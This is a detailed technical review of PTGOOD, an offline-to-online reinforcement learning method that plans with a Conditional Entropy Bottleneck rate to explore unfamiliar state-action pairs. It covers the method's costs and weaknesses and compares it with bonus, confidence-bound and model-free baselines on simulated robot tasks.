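The compression uses the Conditional Entropy Bottleneck, a training objective from information theory. It learns a representation $Z$ of an input $X$ that helps to predict a target $Y$:

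$$\min_Z\; \beta\, I(X;Z \mid Y) - I(Z;Y)$$

The mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ measures how much information $Z$ contains about $Y$. The conditional form $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ measures how much information $Z$ contains about $X$ beyond what $Y$ provides. The objective therefore favours a representation that keeps only the information $X$ and $Y$ share, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it penalises any extra information about $X$.

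In PTGOOD, $X$ is a state-action pair $x$ from the dataset, and the target is a copy $x'$ with each number multiplied by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. The representation should then keep the information that remains when every joint angle, speed and torque changes by up to 1%.

An encoder $e(z \mid x)$ maps the original pair to a distribution over representations, and a backward encoder $b(z \mid x')$ does the same for the noisy copy. For a $z$ drawn from $e(z \mid x)$ and a batch of $K$ pairs, half of the training loss is

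$$\beta \log \frac{e(z \mid x)}{b(z \mid x')} \;-\; \log \frac{b(z \mid x')}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} b(z \mid x'_i)}$$

The other half has the same form with the roles of the two encoders swapped. The left term grows when $z$ contains details of $x$ that the backward encoder can't recover from the noisy copy. The right term compares how well $z$ fits its own noisy copy with how well it fits the others in the batch. Its logarithm is 0 if $z$ fits all copies equally well and reaches its maximum of $\log K$, about 4.6 in a batch of 100, if $z$ fits only its own. Training thus pushes different pairs toward distinguishable representations.

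A second model, the marginal $m(z)$, describes how common each representation is across the dataset. It is a mixture of 32 Gaussians, which can cover separate clusters, such as one for a robot that is tilting and another for a robot on the ground. The rate of a state-action pair is

$$R(x) = \log e(z \mid x) - \log m(z), \qquad z \sim e(z \mid x)$$

In one dimension, if $m$ is a standard Gaussian and the encoder returns a Gaussian centred at $c$ with standard deviation 0.5, the rate at $z = c$ is $0.69 + c^2/2$. This gives a rate of about 0.7 for a pair encoded at 0, 1.2 for a pair at 1, and 8.7 for a pair at 4. The average rate over $z$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $e(z \mid x)$ and $m(z)$, which measures how much the two distributions differ. This average is never negative, but the rate for a single draw of $z$ can be.

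The rate applies to the state and action together, so an ordinary torque gets a high rate if the robot applies it in mid-stride, a state the random controller never reached. This is useful for the stumbling robot, whose dataset lacks states as well as actions.

The rate also differs from ensemble disagreement, because it can be high even when all the models make the same prediction for a full stride.

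The weak point is that the encoder was trained only on pairs from the dataset. An unfamiliar pair should land where $m$ is small, but no term in the loss forces it to. In the illustration above, if the encoder placed a full stride at 0.5, the rate would be 0.8 and the stride would look like a stumble. McInroe and colleagues point to computer vision, where researchers have successfully used the rate to detect unfamiliar images, including with this kind of representation. They report no separate check of whether it ranks robot states and actions correctly, so the evidence that it does comes from the returns of the whole algorithm.

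### How the planner picks an action

The planner takes the dynamics model, the encoder, the marginal, the current policy and the current state as inputs. Its settings are a width $w$, a depth $d$ and a noise level $\epsilon$.

1. Sample $w$ actions from the policy in the current state and add Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ to each. These are the candidates.
2. Predict the next state for each candidate.
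3. In each predicted state, sample $w$ more actions from the policy, add noise to them and compute the rate of each new state-action pair.
4. Predict the next state for each of these actions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree reaches the chosen depth.
6. For each candidate, add up all the rates in the branches that grow from it.
7. Execute the candidate with the largest sum, observe the real next state and start again.

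Here is a made-up tree for the stumbling robot, with a width of 2 and two rounds of rates. The robot is upright and can either kick out a leg or lean forward:

| First action | Rate of the action itself | Rates one step later | Rates two steps later | Sum of later rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 6 | 3, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Lean | 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7, 5 | **28** |

The dataset contains plenty of leaning and hardly any kicking, so a planner that looked only at the immediate action would kick. But the kick topples the robot, and the dataset is full of robots lying on the floor. Leaning takes the robot into the start of a stride, where nearly everything is new. In the pseudocode of McInroe and colleagues, the sum starts one step after the first action, so it leaves out that action's rate. Including it would change the totals to 16 and 29 but not the choice.

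The rates depend only on state-action pairs, not on predicted reward or estimated value. The planner would therefore choose leaning just as readily if it made the robot fall in a way the dataset had never recorded.

The planner also searches less than its tree structure suggests, because it chooses only the first action, whereas the cross-entropy method improves every action in a sequence. PTGOOD draws the later actions randomly near the policy, so the sum estimates how much unfamiliarity the noisy policy would meet on average after each candidate. Suppose one of a candidate's 25 continuations leads somewhere very new, with a rate of 30, and the other 24 have rates of 1. That candidate gets 54 from this round. A candidate whose continuations all have a rate of 3 gets 75 and wins, although the planner has already found a route to a much less familiar place.

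Each level of the tree has $w$ times as many branches as the one before, and the planner adds the rates without discounting, so the last level dominates the sum. It holds about 80% of the rates at a width of 5, 90% at a width of 10 and 98% at a width of 50. The planner therefore effectively chooses the first action that leads to the most unfamiliar situations at the end of the horizon.

The model's errors compound over a rollout, so it is least accurate at the later steps, and badly wrong predictions also tend to look unfamiliar. If the model predicts a knee angle that no robot could have, the encoder may well assign it a high rate, meaning it looks unfamiliar. The planner can then favour actions merely because the model predicts their outcomes badly. Taking such an action produces a real transition that corrects the model, but that transition may be an ordinary stumble that the dataset already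 covers.

### Reaching high reward without scoring it

The planner is linked to the task's reward only through the policy it samples from. McInroe and colleagues argue that each update moves the policy toward nearby actions with higher value, so exploring close to the improving policy should lead to regions of increasingly high reward. Scoring actions with the Q-function is an alternative, but it takes more computation, and Q-values may be too high outside the data.

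The argument is sound where small changes to an action have small effects. If $a^*$ is the best action in a state, its value typically falls off around it as

$$Q(s, a^* + \delta) \approx Q(s, a^*) - \tfrac{k}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where $k$ describes how sharply the value drops. For a robot with $n$ motors, random noise of variance $\epsilon$ on each motor costs $\tfrac{k}{2} n \epsilon$ per step on average. A small $\epsilon$ therefore keeps the agent close to the best return it knows how to get, provided that the policy has found $a^*$.

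Selecting by the rate gives the noise a larger effect than this average suggests. On the one-legged Hopper, the noise variance is 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32 on torques that range from −1 to 1. Averaged over ten steps, purely random noise on one motor shifts the torque by about 0.1 in either direction, because the draws mostly cancel. If the rate rises steadily with that torque, the planner picks the largest of 50 draws at every step, which is about 0.71 above the policy's choice on average. A persistent push of that size can take the robot to states that random noise would almost never reach. It can also take the robot to states of much lower value if the value drops sharply in that direction, for example when a hop needs a precise landing.

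The right amount of noise therefore depends on the robot, and McInroe and colleagues ran five levels on every task. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, these ranged from 0.05 to 2.5. On Humanoid they ranged from 0.00005 to 0.3. The pattern was the same on all tasks. With too little noise, returns dropped slightly because the agent explored less. With too much, they dropped a great deal, and McInroe and colleagues suggest that the exploration had become nearly random. The final settings were:

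| Task | Offline data | Noise variance | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | random | 0.15 | 5 | 10 |
| Walker | random | 0.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Walker | medium replay | 0.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Hopper | random | 0.1 | 50 | 3 |
| Ant (four legs) | random | 0.025 | 50 | 3 |
| Ant | medium replay | 0.025 | 10 | 5 |
| Humanoid | medium replay | 0.005 | 50 | 3 |

"Medium replay" data contain everything that an agent stored while it learned online from scratch up to a mediocre level of performance.

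The best variance for Walker is 60 times that for Humanoid. Part of the difference is probably due to the number of motors, since Humanoid has 17 and noise does more harm as $n$ grows. Another likely reason is that a fall ends the episode in Hopper, Ant and Humanoid but not in HalfCheetah or this version of Walker, so large deviations do less harm in the last two.

This search would be hard to repeat on a real robot, because trying five noise levels for 50,000 steps each takes 250,000 real steps, five times the method's intended budget. It doesn't make the comparison unfair, since McInroe and colleagues also tuned the competing methods separately for each task and dataset. But the reported returns show what PTGOOD can do after someone has found the right noise level. McInroe and colleagues suggest adapting the noise during planning as a future improvement.

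PTGOOD ended with the highest average return on all seven combinations of task and dataset. The experiments don't show how much the rate contributed, because the unguided version of the agent samples its policy without either the extra noise or the planner. A run that added the same noise and chose among the candidates at random would separate the two effects, but McInroe and colleagues report no such run. They also don't report returns for different planning depths on the same task, so the experiments don't directly measure how much looking ahead helps.

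### When staying near the policy fails

The planner's score accounts for only one bad outcome, a fall that ends the episode. McInroe and colleagues set the rate to zero in predicted states that would end the episode, so that the planner has no incentive to explore those paths. If the kick in the made-up tree ended the episode immediately, its sum would drop from 10 to 0. Because rates are otherwise mostly positive, this amounts to a small reward for staying upright, which is the only task knowledge in the score.

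The rule works only if the learned model predicts the fall, and a model trained on shuffling gaits may not predict that a lunge ends in one. The rule also has no effect where a fall doesn't end the episode. A HalfCheetah that flips onto its back can carry on, and if the dataset has few upside-down cheetahs, the rate is high in those states. Only the limit on noise and the policy's tendency to run keep the planner away from them.

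The argument has a more serious problem when the dataset is already good. An expert's recordings contain the best actions, so the familiar actions have the highest reward and the planner's two criteria conflict. PTGOOD would still choose the least familiar candidate at every step. McInroe and colleagues deliberately avoided this case by testing only datasets from which current algorithms could not learn an optimal policy offline.

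They also required that offline training beat a random agent, because otherwise the starting policy gives the planner no useful place to explore. In an appendix they tried two tasks that break this requirement, in which a simulated robot hand has to open a door or manipulate a pen. The reward is always −5 or 5, and the datasets cover a very small part of what the hand can do. They expected an agent that skipped offline training to be hard to beat on these tasks, and it was. The two-valued reward also weakens the argument, because policy updates move toward higher reward only if nearby actions earn different rewards, and before the first success they all earn −5.

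The starting policy can also mislead the planner when its value estimates are wrong. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents trained offline often do poorly during fine-tuning because of inaccurate value estimates, and that random initialisation works better in some cases. For example, if the Q-function overvalues dragging the body along the floor, the policy drags often, and PTGOOD looks for unfamiliar ways to drag. Real transitions will lower those estimates over time, but collecting them uses up environment steps.

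Even with accurate values, the best nearby behaviour may be only a local optimum. Suppose a robot has learned a fast shuffle, and every gait between shuffling and running is slower than either. Policy updates improve the shuffle, and small noise only varies it. To reach running, the planner would need to pick a long series of actions that each seem worse under the current policy. The persistent push toward unfamiliar states could do this by luck, since it ignores reward, but the noise variance of 0.005 on Humanoid leaves it little room.

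None of this showed up in the main experiments. McInroe and colleagues report that PTGOOD found the optimal policy within 50,000 steps on every combination, including those with random data. Those tasks give an informative reward at nearly every step, such as the robot's speed, and following the policy toward higher reward works best under those conditions.

### A rate that does not change

PTGOOD trains the encoder and the marginal offline, and McInroe and colleagues describe no later update. They define the rate relative to the behaviour policy, so it measures how much an action differs from the offline dataset, not from the data the agent has collected since. If a mid-stride push-off has a rate of 9 at the first real environment step, it still has a rate of 9 after the robot has made 5,000 such push-offs.

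This keeps the planner's target stable, and the agent doesn't have to refit anything. It also keeps the rate from fading so fast that the agent abandons a promising region before the policy has learned to use it. A robot that has just discovered how to stride probably needs many more strides, and they will remain unlike anything in the dataset.

But a fixed rate does not show when the agent has collected enough data from a region. Suppose the offline data contain no ice, and the robot finds an icy patch during fine-tuning. The patch gets a high rate on every visit. The agent may keep choosing it long after the dynamics models have nothing left to learn about it, as long as the policy passes close enough for the planner to sample it. An ensemble's disagreement about the average outcome would have shrunk by then.

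The problem grows with the share of new data. The Walker medium-replay dataset has only 22,000 transitions, so by the end of fine-tuning the new transitions outnumber the old ones by more than two to one, and the rate reflects less than a third of the real data. The Ant random dataset has a million transitions, so the new ones remain a small share.

In practice, changes in the policy limit this problem. The planner chooses only among actions near the current policy, so as the policy improves, it reaches different states and samples different candidates. Once the robot walks well, though, nearly all of its candidates lie outside a dataset of stumbles. The rates then compare unfamiliar actions with each other, and their ranking may be close to arbitrary because the encoder was not trained in that region. Periodically refitting the encoder and the marginal on all the data would address this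 without changing the reward, but McInroe and colleagues do not report trying it.

### What the tree costs

The number of predictions per real action depends on how one reads the description. In the main text, McInroe and colleagues write that the planner repeats its sampling and prediction $d$ times, which gives a tree with $w + w^2 + \dots + w^d$ predictions. In the pseudocode, the planner predicts one step for the $w$ candidates and then runs a loop $d$ more times, which adds a level of $w^{d+1}$ predictions:

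| Width and depth | Predictions, main text | Predictions, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 3 | 127,550 | 6,377,550 |
| 10 and 5 | 111,110 | 1,111,110 |
| 5 and 10 | 12,207,030 | 61,035,155 |
| 100,000 and 1 | 100,000 | 10,000,100,000 |

Even these pseudocode figures assume a correction, because the pseudocode empties its list of sampled actions only after it has gone through all the states on a level. If implemented as written, the planner would apply the first state's actions again in the second state, the first two states' actions again in the third, and so on. With a width of 50, the second round of predictions would then produce 63,750 states instead of 2,500, and the third about 100 billion. This is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up.

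The published timings support the smaller tree. McInroe and colleagues measured how long the planner takes to choose 10,000 actions, first using the rate alone and then also computing Q-values:

| Width and depth | Rate only | With Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 1 | 215 s | 219 s |
| 50 and 3 | 340 s | 791 s |
| 10 and 5 | 339 s | 754 s |

At a width of 100,000 and a depth of 1, the planner took about 22 milliseconds per action, far too short for the 10 billion predictions that a second level would need. The three trees also have nearly equal values of $w^d$ (100,000, 125,000 and 100,000), which fits a tree $d$ levels deep. But a tree of depth 1 has no rates beyond the first action, so in that test the planner must have scored the first actions or had nothing to rank. The main text and the pseudocode both leave out the first actions' rates.

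There does not seem to be any published code that would settle these questions. McInroe's publication list links to code for two other papers from 2023 but not for this one, and McInroe's newer homepage links only to the papers. Anyone who reimplements PTGOOD has to choose the depth of the tree and whether to count the first action's rate. Counting that rate should matter little at the published settings, because the last level of the tree supplies at least 80% of the rates, but the choice of depth can multiply the computation by 50.

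Leaving out the Q-values cut planning time by more than half on the two deeper trees. Over 50,000 real steps, planning with the tree of width 50 and depth 3 takes about 28 minutes without them and 66 minutes with them. McInroe and colleagues compared the two versions only on speed, not on returns.

They also did not time width 5 and depth 10, the setting they used on three of the seven tasks. It needs about 100 times as many predictions as the trees they timed. If planning time grows in proportion, each action would take over 3 seconds to plan, and the whole run would need about two days of planning. An implementation can cut this substantially by skipping the last round of predictions, whose states never receive a rate. At width 5, that round makes up about 80% of all predictions.

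A physical robot has to act in real time, whereas a simulator can be paused while the planner runs. A controller that sends commands 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each one, and the fastest planning tree in the timing test takes 22 milliseconds.

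## PTGOOD compared with reward bonuses, confidence bounds and model-free methods

PTGOOD's planner makes more than a hundred thousand model predictions for each real action, while simpler ways of exploring make almost none. To see how much the extra computation helps, McInroe and colleagues compared PTGOOD with eight other methods on seven task and offline dataset combinations. They fine-tuned each agent for 50,000 real steps, ran five random seeds of each method, and measured returns over ten evaluation episodes after every 1,000 steps.

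Five of the eight baselines use the same base agent as PTGOOD, MBPO with soft actor-critic, and differ from it mainly in how they choose actions. The Naive agent pretrains offline and then samples actions from its policy. The No Pretrain agent starts from random weights but learns from both the offline and new data. RND/DeRL explores with a reward bonus, and UCB(Q) and UCB(T) explore with confidence bounds. The other three baselines, Cal-QL, PROTO and PEX, are model-free methods designed for offline-to-online fine-tuning.

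### A bonus added to the reward

Random network distillation (RND) pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the states the agent has seen. It predicts well for familiar states and badly for others, so its error can serve as a bonus. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) gives the formula in the version for soft actor-critic:

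$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| f_{\psi}(s) - f_{\bar\psi}(s) \|^2$$

Here $f_{\bar\psi}$ is the fixed network and $f_\psi$ is the one that learns. The agent trains on $r = r^e + \lambda r^{\text{int}}$, where $r^e$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ weights the bonus. This bonus depends only on the state, whereas PTGOOD's rate also depends on the action. The bonus also shrinks as the agent revisits a state, because $f_\psi$ keeps learning.

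An agent can't explore during offline training, so its Q-function learns the task reward alone until fine-tuning starts, when the exploration bonus is added. If the stumbling robot's shuffle earns 1 per step, its value is about 100 at a discount of 0.99. If unfamiliar states have an RND error of 0.2, visiting them at every step adds about 2 to the value when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and about 1,000 when $\lambda$ is 50. With the larger bonus, nearly everything the Q-function learned offline has to be replaced, and the robot will prefer any unfamiliar state, even one where it is falling over. The values then have to come down again as the bonus fades.

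McInroe and colleagues tested bonus weights of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 on random data from HalfCheetah and Walker. In both environments, large weights made returns drop sharply as soon as fine-tuning began, which means the agent lost the pretrained policy. Small weights avoided this drop on HalfCheetah, but the agent performed only about as well as it did with no bonus.

To fix this, they train two agents, as in Decoupled RL (DeRL). Both start from the offline pretraining. The exploration agent learns from the reward plus the bonus and controls the robot. The exploitation agent learns from the task reward alone, using the data the exploration agent collects, and performance is measured only by its returns. A large bonus can then ruin the exploration agent's policy without directly affecting the exploitation agent's.

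In this arrangement, the exploitation agent never acts during training. Like the passive agent in the experiment by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, it can't correct its errors by trying the actions it overestimates.

Mark, Sharma and Tajwar (2023), in *Offline Retraining For Online RL*, also found that the usual way of adding reward bonuses can fail to produce a good policy. They also use separate policies for data collection and evaluation, but they train the evaluation policy from scratch with pessimistic offline methods, which are designed for a learner that cannot test its estimates.

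Three years later, researchers still tune the weight of the bonus case by case. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses a separate Q-function for the RND bonus, but still tries weights of 0.3, 1 and 3 on each task and dataset and reports the best. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) uses the same prediction error as a bonus in online training and as a penalty in offline training, again with weights specific to each dataset. An agent trained offline with the penalty and then online with the bonus would have to unlearn the penalty and learn a bonus for the same unfamiliar states when fine-tuning began.

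### Uncertainty added to the value

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods leave the reward alone and change only the choice of action. The agent trains several Q-functions, samples some candidate actions from its policy and picks the one with the highest score

$$U(s, a) = \mu_Q(s, a) + \lambda\,\sigma_Q(s, a)$$

where $\mu_Q$ is the average of the estimates for an action and $\sigma_Q$ their standard deviation. If the networks value the shuffle at 80 with a spread of 2 and the lunge at 70 with a spread of 15, the agent shuffles at $\lambda = 0$ and lunges at $\lambda = 1$. This is UCB(Q). The variant UCB(T) uses the same value estimate but replaces $\sigma_Q$ with the disagreement among the dynamics models about the next state. McInroe and colleagues gave both variants seven networks and tried weights of 1, 10 and 50.

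The PTGOOD paper calls both methods myopic because each considers the effect of exploring only on the next state. This criticism fits UCB(T) exactly. Suppose a robot can kick or lean forward, and the offline data contains many examples of leaning. The dynamics models then make similar predictions about leaning, so UCB(T) gives it almost no bonus, even if it leads into an unfamiliar stride.

It fits UCB(Q) less well. A Q-value estimates all future reward, so if the networks give a stride different values, training can propagate that difference back to the lean before it. But this requires transitions from the lean to the stride, and a dataset of stumbles has few of them.

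It is also unclear which ensemble's disagreement to use, since a model-based agent could have ensembles of reward models, Q-functions, dynamics models or policies. McInroe and colleagues trained all four on random HalfCheetah data, then measured how much the members of each ensemble disagreed on 2,500 expert transitions, which a random controller would rarely produce. They did the same for Hopper. If all four kinds of disagreement measured unfamiliarity in the same way, they would rank the expert transitions in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this similarity on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, with 0 for unrelated ones.

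| Pair of ensembles | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Reward and transition | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Reward and policy | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Value and transition | 0.55 | −0.57 |
| Value and policy | −0.41 | −0.67 |
| Transition and policy | 0.08 | 0.53 |

UCB(Q) uses an ensemble of Q-functions to measure uncertainty, and UCB(T) uses an ensemble of dynamics models. The two ensembles largely agree on which transitions are uncertain in HalfCheetah. In Hopper they largely contradict each other, and the transitions where the Q-functions' estimates differ most tend to be ones where the dynamics models make similar predictions.

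This makes it hard to argue for any one ensemble in advance, but the test ranks transitions from many different states, while a UCB agent ranks candidate actions in a single state. Two ensembles could rank the states differently by uncertainty and still lead the agent to the same action in each one. With the uncertainty measure McInroe and colleagues use, the policy networks can't help the agent choose between actions, because they take only the state as input and their disagreement is the same for every candidate action.

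### Returns after 50,000 steps

These are the average returns of the six model-based agents at the end of fine-tuning, with one standard deviation across seeds:

| Task and data | PTGOOD | Naive | No Pretrain | RND/DeRL | UCB(Q) | UCB(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | **8,867 ± 88** | 7,434 ± 782 | 7,249 ± 814 | 6,782 ± 2,013 | 7,300 ± 861 | 8,170 ± 513 |
| Walker, random | **959 ± 8** | 736 ± 40 | 668 ± 88 | 677 ± 63 | 740 ± 50 | 811 ± 68 |
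| Hopper, random | **3,246 ± 123** | 1,576 ± 880 | 1,231 ± 648 | 1,818 ± 786 | 2,037 ± 382 | 2,251 ± 830 |
| Ant, random | **5,624 ± 235** | 4,663 ± 626 | 3,703 ± 901 | 5,258 ± 191 | 5,290 ± 272 | 5,022 ± 299 |
| Walker, medium replay | **953 ± 6** | 732 ± 21 | 778 ± 93 | 700 ± 164 | 783 ± 75 | 772 ± 93 |
| Ant, medium replay | **5,866 ± 114** | 4,973 ± 337 | 4,777 ± 1,085 | 4,836 ± 695 | 5,328 ± 224 | 4,509 ± 1,364 |
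| Humanoid, medium replay | **15,050 ± 878** | 11,706 ± 3,403 | 10,723 ± 3,903 | 1,954 ± 1,199 | 13,183 ± 885 | 12,079 ± 2,461 |

The model-free methods did worse than PTGOOD everywhere, and often much worse:

| Task and data | Cal-QL | PROTO | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | −315 ± 122 | 7,877 ± 703 | 4,953 ± 454 |
| Walker, random | 45 ± 4 | 583 ± 282 | 83 ± 21 |
| Hopper, random | 57 ± 39 | 511 ± 298 | 1,889 ± 951 |
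| Ant, random | −309 ± 575 | 1,174 ± 291 | 1,436 ± 482 |
| Walker, medium replay | 106 ± 57 | 874 ± 66 | 541 ± 65 |
| Ant, medium replay | 990 ± 864 | 1,696 ± 595 | 2,960 ± 119 |
| Humanoid, medium replay | 381 ± 174 | 696 ± 120 | 8,320 ± 4,187 |

PTGOOD had the highest average on all seven combinations. McInroe and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant on five, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads. Recomputing the test from the rounded figures, against the best rival, gives a p-value below 0.05 on four combinations, about 0.055 on Hopper and on Walker with medium-replay data, and 0.07 on Ant with random data, so the fifth significant case must be close to the threshold. Five seeds are few, and the rivals' large spread on Hopper makes it hard to detect what may well be the biggest real difference.

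PTGOOD's return was 18% to 30% higher than the Naive agent's on six combinations and about twice as high on Hopper. It was 6% to 18% higher than that of the best competing method in each case on six combinations, and 44% higher on Hopper. So a confidence bound provides a good part of the benefit with a small fraction of the computation, except on Hopper. PTGOOD was also much more consistent. Its five Walker runs ended within a few points of each other, partly because returns there are capped at 1,000.

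Guided exploration did not always help. RND/DeRL finished below the Naive agent on five of the seven combinations. The largest loss by far was on Humanoid, where it scored 1,954 against the Naive agent's 11,706. McInroe and colleagues don't explain this result, but a likely cause seems to be that the exploitation agent never acts, so overvalued actions go uncorrected, and a humanoid with 17 motors has many of them. UCB(Q) fell slightly below the Naive agent on HalfCheetah, as did UCB(T) on Ant with medium-replay data.

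The rank correlations did not predict which confidence bound would work. UCB(T) did better on three combinations and UCB(Q) on four. Their final returns differed by 870 on HalfCheetah, where their ensembles mostly rank uncertainty similarly, and by 214 on Hopper, where their rankings conflict. Both gaps are about 10% of the return and roughly within the spread between seeds.

McInroe and colleagues tuned most of the rivals for each combination. They ran three seeds per setting, kept the best setting and added two more seeds. The final average therefore includes the runs used to choose the setting, which biases it slightly upward. If four settings were equally good and single runs varied with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best three-seed average would be about $0.6\sigma$ too high, and the two new seeds would reduce that to about $0.36\sigma$. The Naive and No Pretrain agents had nothing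 to tune, so they did not get this advantage. The effect is small for PTGOOD because its runs varied little.

Unlike the tuned methods, PROTO was run with its published settings, because its inventors had found it insensitive to them. It came second on Walker with medium-replay data and third on HalfCheetah, but failed on Ant and Humanoid, where different settings might have helped.

### Why the rivals stopped improving

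On both Walker datasets, several rival methods plateaued at returns of 700 to 800. To look for the cause, McInroe and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy (how varied its actions are) during fine-tuning, along with the disagreement within the ensembles that guide the UCB agents.

The disagreement started high and fell sharply at about the time the returns levelled off. The entropy of the Naive and UCB agents also fell steadily, while PTGOOD's stayed relatively high. Falling entropy matters to a UCB agent because it chooses among samples from its own policy. If the standard deviation of one torque drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the most extreme of 50 samples lies about 0.1 from the average instead of more than 1. The samples are then so similar that even a large uncertainty bonus makes almost no difference to the action chosen. PTGOOD avoids this by adding noise to every candidate. On Walker,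 that noise has a standard deviation of 0.55, however narrow the policy becomes.

A UCB agent with the same added noise might also have avoided the plateau, but McInroe and colleagues report no such run. Falling disagreement is ambiguous too, because disagreement would also fall for a successful agent once it had learned its surroundings.

They then asked whether the rivals had missed something that PTGOOD found. At the end of fine-tuning they recorded ten episodes from each agent and had each rival's Q-function evaluate PTGOOD's episodes and its own:

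| Data | Agent | Average Q-value on PTGOOD's episodes | Average Q-value on its own episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium replay | Naive | 51.1 ± 4.3 | 62.6 ± 2.8 |
| Medium replay | UCB(Q) | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 64.1 ± 3.8 |
| Medium replay | UCB(T) | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 3.7 |
| Random | Naive | 46.8 ± 2.8 | 54.1 ± 4.3 |
| Random | UCB(Q) | 68.7 ± 2.4 | 79.2 ± 4.1 |
| Random | UCB(T) | 71.6 ± 3.9 | 79.7 ± 3.6 |

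In all six cases, the agent estimated the value of its own behaviour to be 7 to 15 points higher than that of PTGOOD's, although PTGOOD earned higher returns. McInroe and colleagues conclude that the competing methods undervalue regions they never explored and overvalue familiar ones.

The rival agent may plausibly undervalue the better region, and it would then have no reason to go there and correct the mistake. But a Q-function estimates the return from taking one action and then following the agent's own policy. An agent that can only shuffle might earn little from the middle of PTGOOD's stride because it would fall at the next step, and a low estimate would then be correct. A fairer test would start the rival in those states and compare its actual returns with its Q-function's estimates.

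The evidence that the Q-function ranks the two behaviours wrongly is stronger than the evidence that it inflates their values. The Naive agent averaged about 0.73 reward per step on both datasets, which would make its behaviour worth roughly 73 at the usual discount of 0.99. Its Q-function gave lower estimates, 62.6 on one dataset and 54.1 on the other.

### Datasets that leave room for exploration

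The seven datasets were deliberately chosen to be too poor for training an optimal policy offline, which suits a method that explores outside the data. Four of them come from random actions. The medium-replay datasets collected for the paper come from an MBPO agent that stopped learning at a return of 400 on Walker, 3,000 on Ant and 6,000 on Humanoid, which is 40% to 51% of the returns PTGOOD later reached.

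The choice is defensible, since an agent with optimal offline training has no use for fine-tuning. It also disadvantages methods that keep the policy near the data. The clearest example is Cal-QL, which starts from a pessimistic offline algorithm and corrects its values for fine-tuning. McInroe and colleagues gave it 2 million online steps, 40 times the normal budget, to check whether it was just slow to learn. It still learned almost nothing useful from any random dataset or from the Humanoid data, but it eventually reached an optimal policy on Walker and Ant with medium-replay data. Pessimism therefore hindered Cal-QL throughout, though on those two datasets it slowed learning without making the final policy worse.

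Li and colleagues find that a design can succeed in one setting and fail in another. The seven combinations don't include a strong dataset, such as expert recordings.

The two robot-hand tasks, which have narrow datasets, are the only comparison outside the chosen range. Over 100,000 steps, McInroe and colleagues compared PTGOOD with Cal-QL, PROTO, PEX and an agent that skipped pretraining, which was hard to beat. Similar results occur on other tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* includes one example where training from scratch with the offline data was ahead of fine-tuning from the start, and another where it overtook fine-tuning later. In the main PTGOOD experiment, however, the Naive agent did better than No Pretrain on six of seven combinations, although the gap was often small compared with the spread.

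### Checks by other researchers

PTGOOD seems to have no independent replication. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025) mention it in a clause on exploration techniques in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a more obvious place for a comparison because it introduces another model-based method, HiP3, which trains a pool of policies offline, from optimistic to pessimistic, and picks among them during fine-tuning. Its main comparisons do not include PTGOOD.

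The HiP3 experiments do include several of PTGOOD's rivals on the same two tasks from the D4RL benchmark, with 100,000 online steps instead of 50,000. D4RL scores set a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Its reference returns are about −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, and −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, so it is possible to put McInroe and colleagues' returns on the same scale:

| Method, random data | HalfCheetah, 50,000 steps (McInroe and colleagues) | HalfCheetah, 100,000 steps (HiP3 experiments) | Hopper, 50,000 steps (McInroe and colleagues) | Hopper, 100,000 steps (HiP3 experiments) |
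|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGOOD | 74 | – | 100 | – |
| HiP3 | – | 83 | – | 106 |
| MBPO with no offline data | – | 66 | – | 98 |
| PEX | 42 | 57 | 59 | 22 |
| Cal-QL | 0 | 15 | 2 | 13 |

The comparison is loose because the code, tuning and budgets differ, but three results are still informative. Cal-QL's failure on random data is not specific to McInroe and colleagues' setup, since it also scored poorly when others ran it for twice as many steps. Plain MBPO, which never saw the offline data, nearly matched PTGOOD's Hopper score by step 100,000, so PTGOOD's advantage there is probably speed, saving at most about 50,000 steps over training from scratch. PTGOOD's score of 74 on HalfCheetah is well below expert level, which contradicts McInroe and colleagues' statement that it finds the optimal policy on every combination.

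McInroe and colleagues call their Hopper dataset "random" in the main results and "medium replay" in the appendix that describes the datasets. The data were almost certainly random, because Cal-QL learned nothing useful on them even in 2 million steps, and in the HiP3 experiments it scored 12.7 on random Hopper data and 95.1 on medium-replay data. For the tuning of RND/DeRL, the text lists bonus weights of 0.1, 5, 10 and 25, but the plots show 0.1, 1, 5 and 25.

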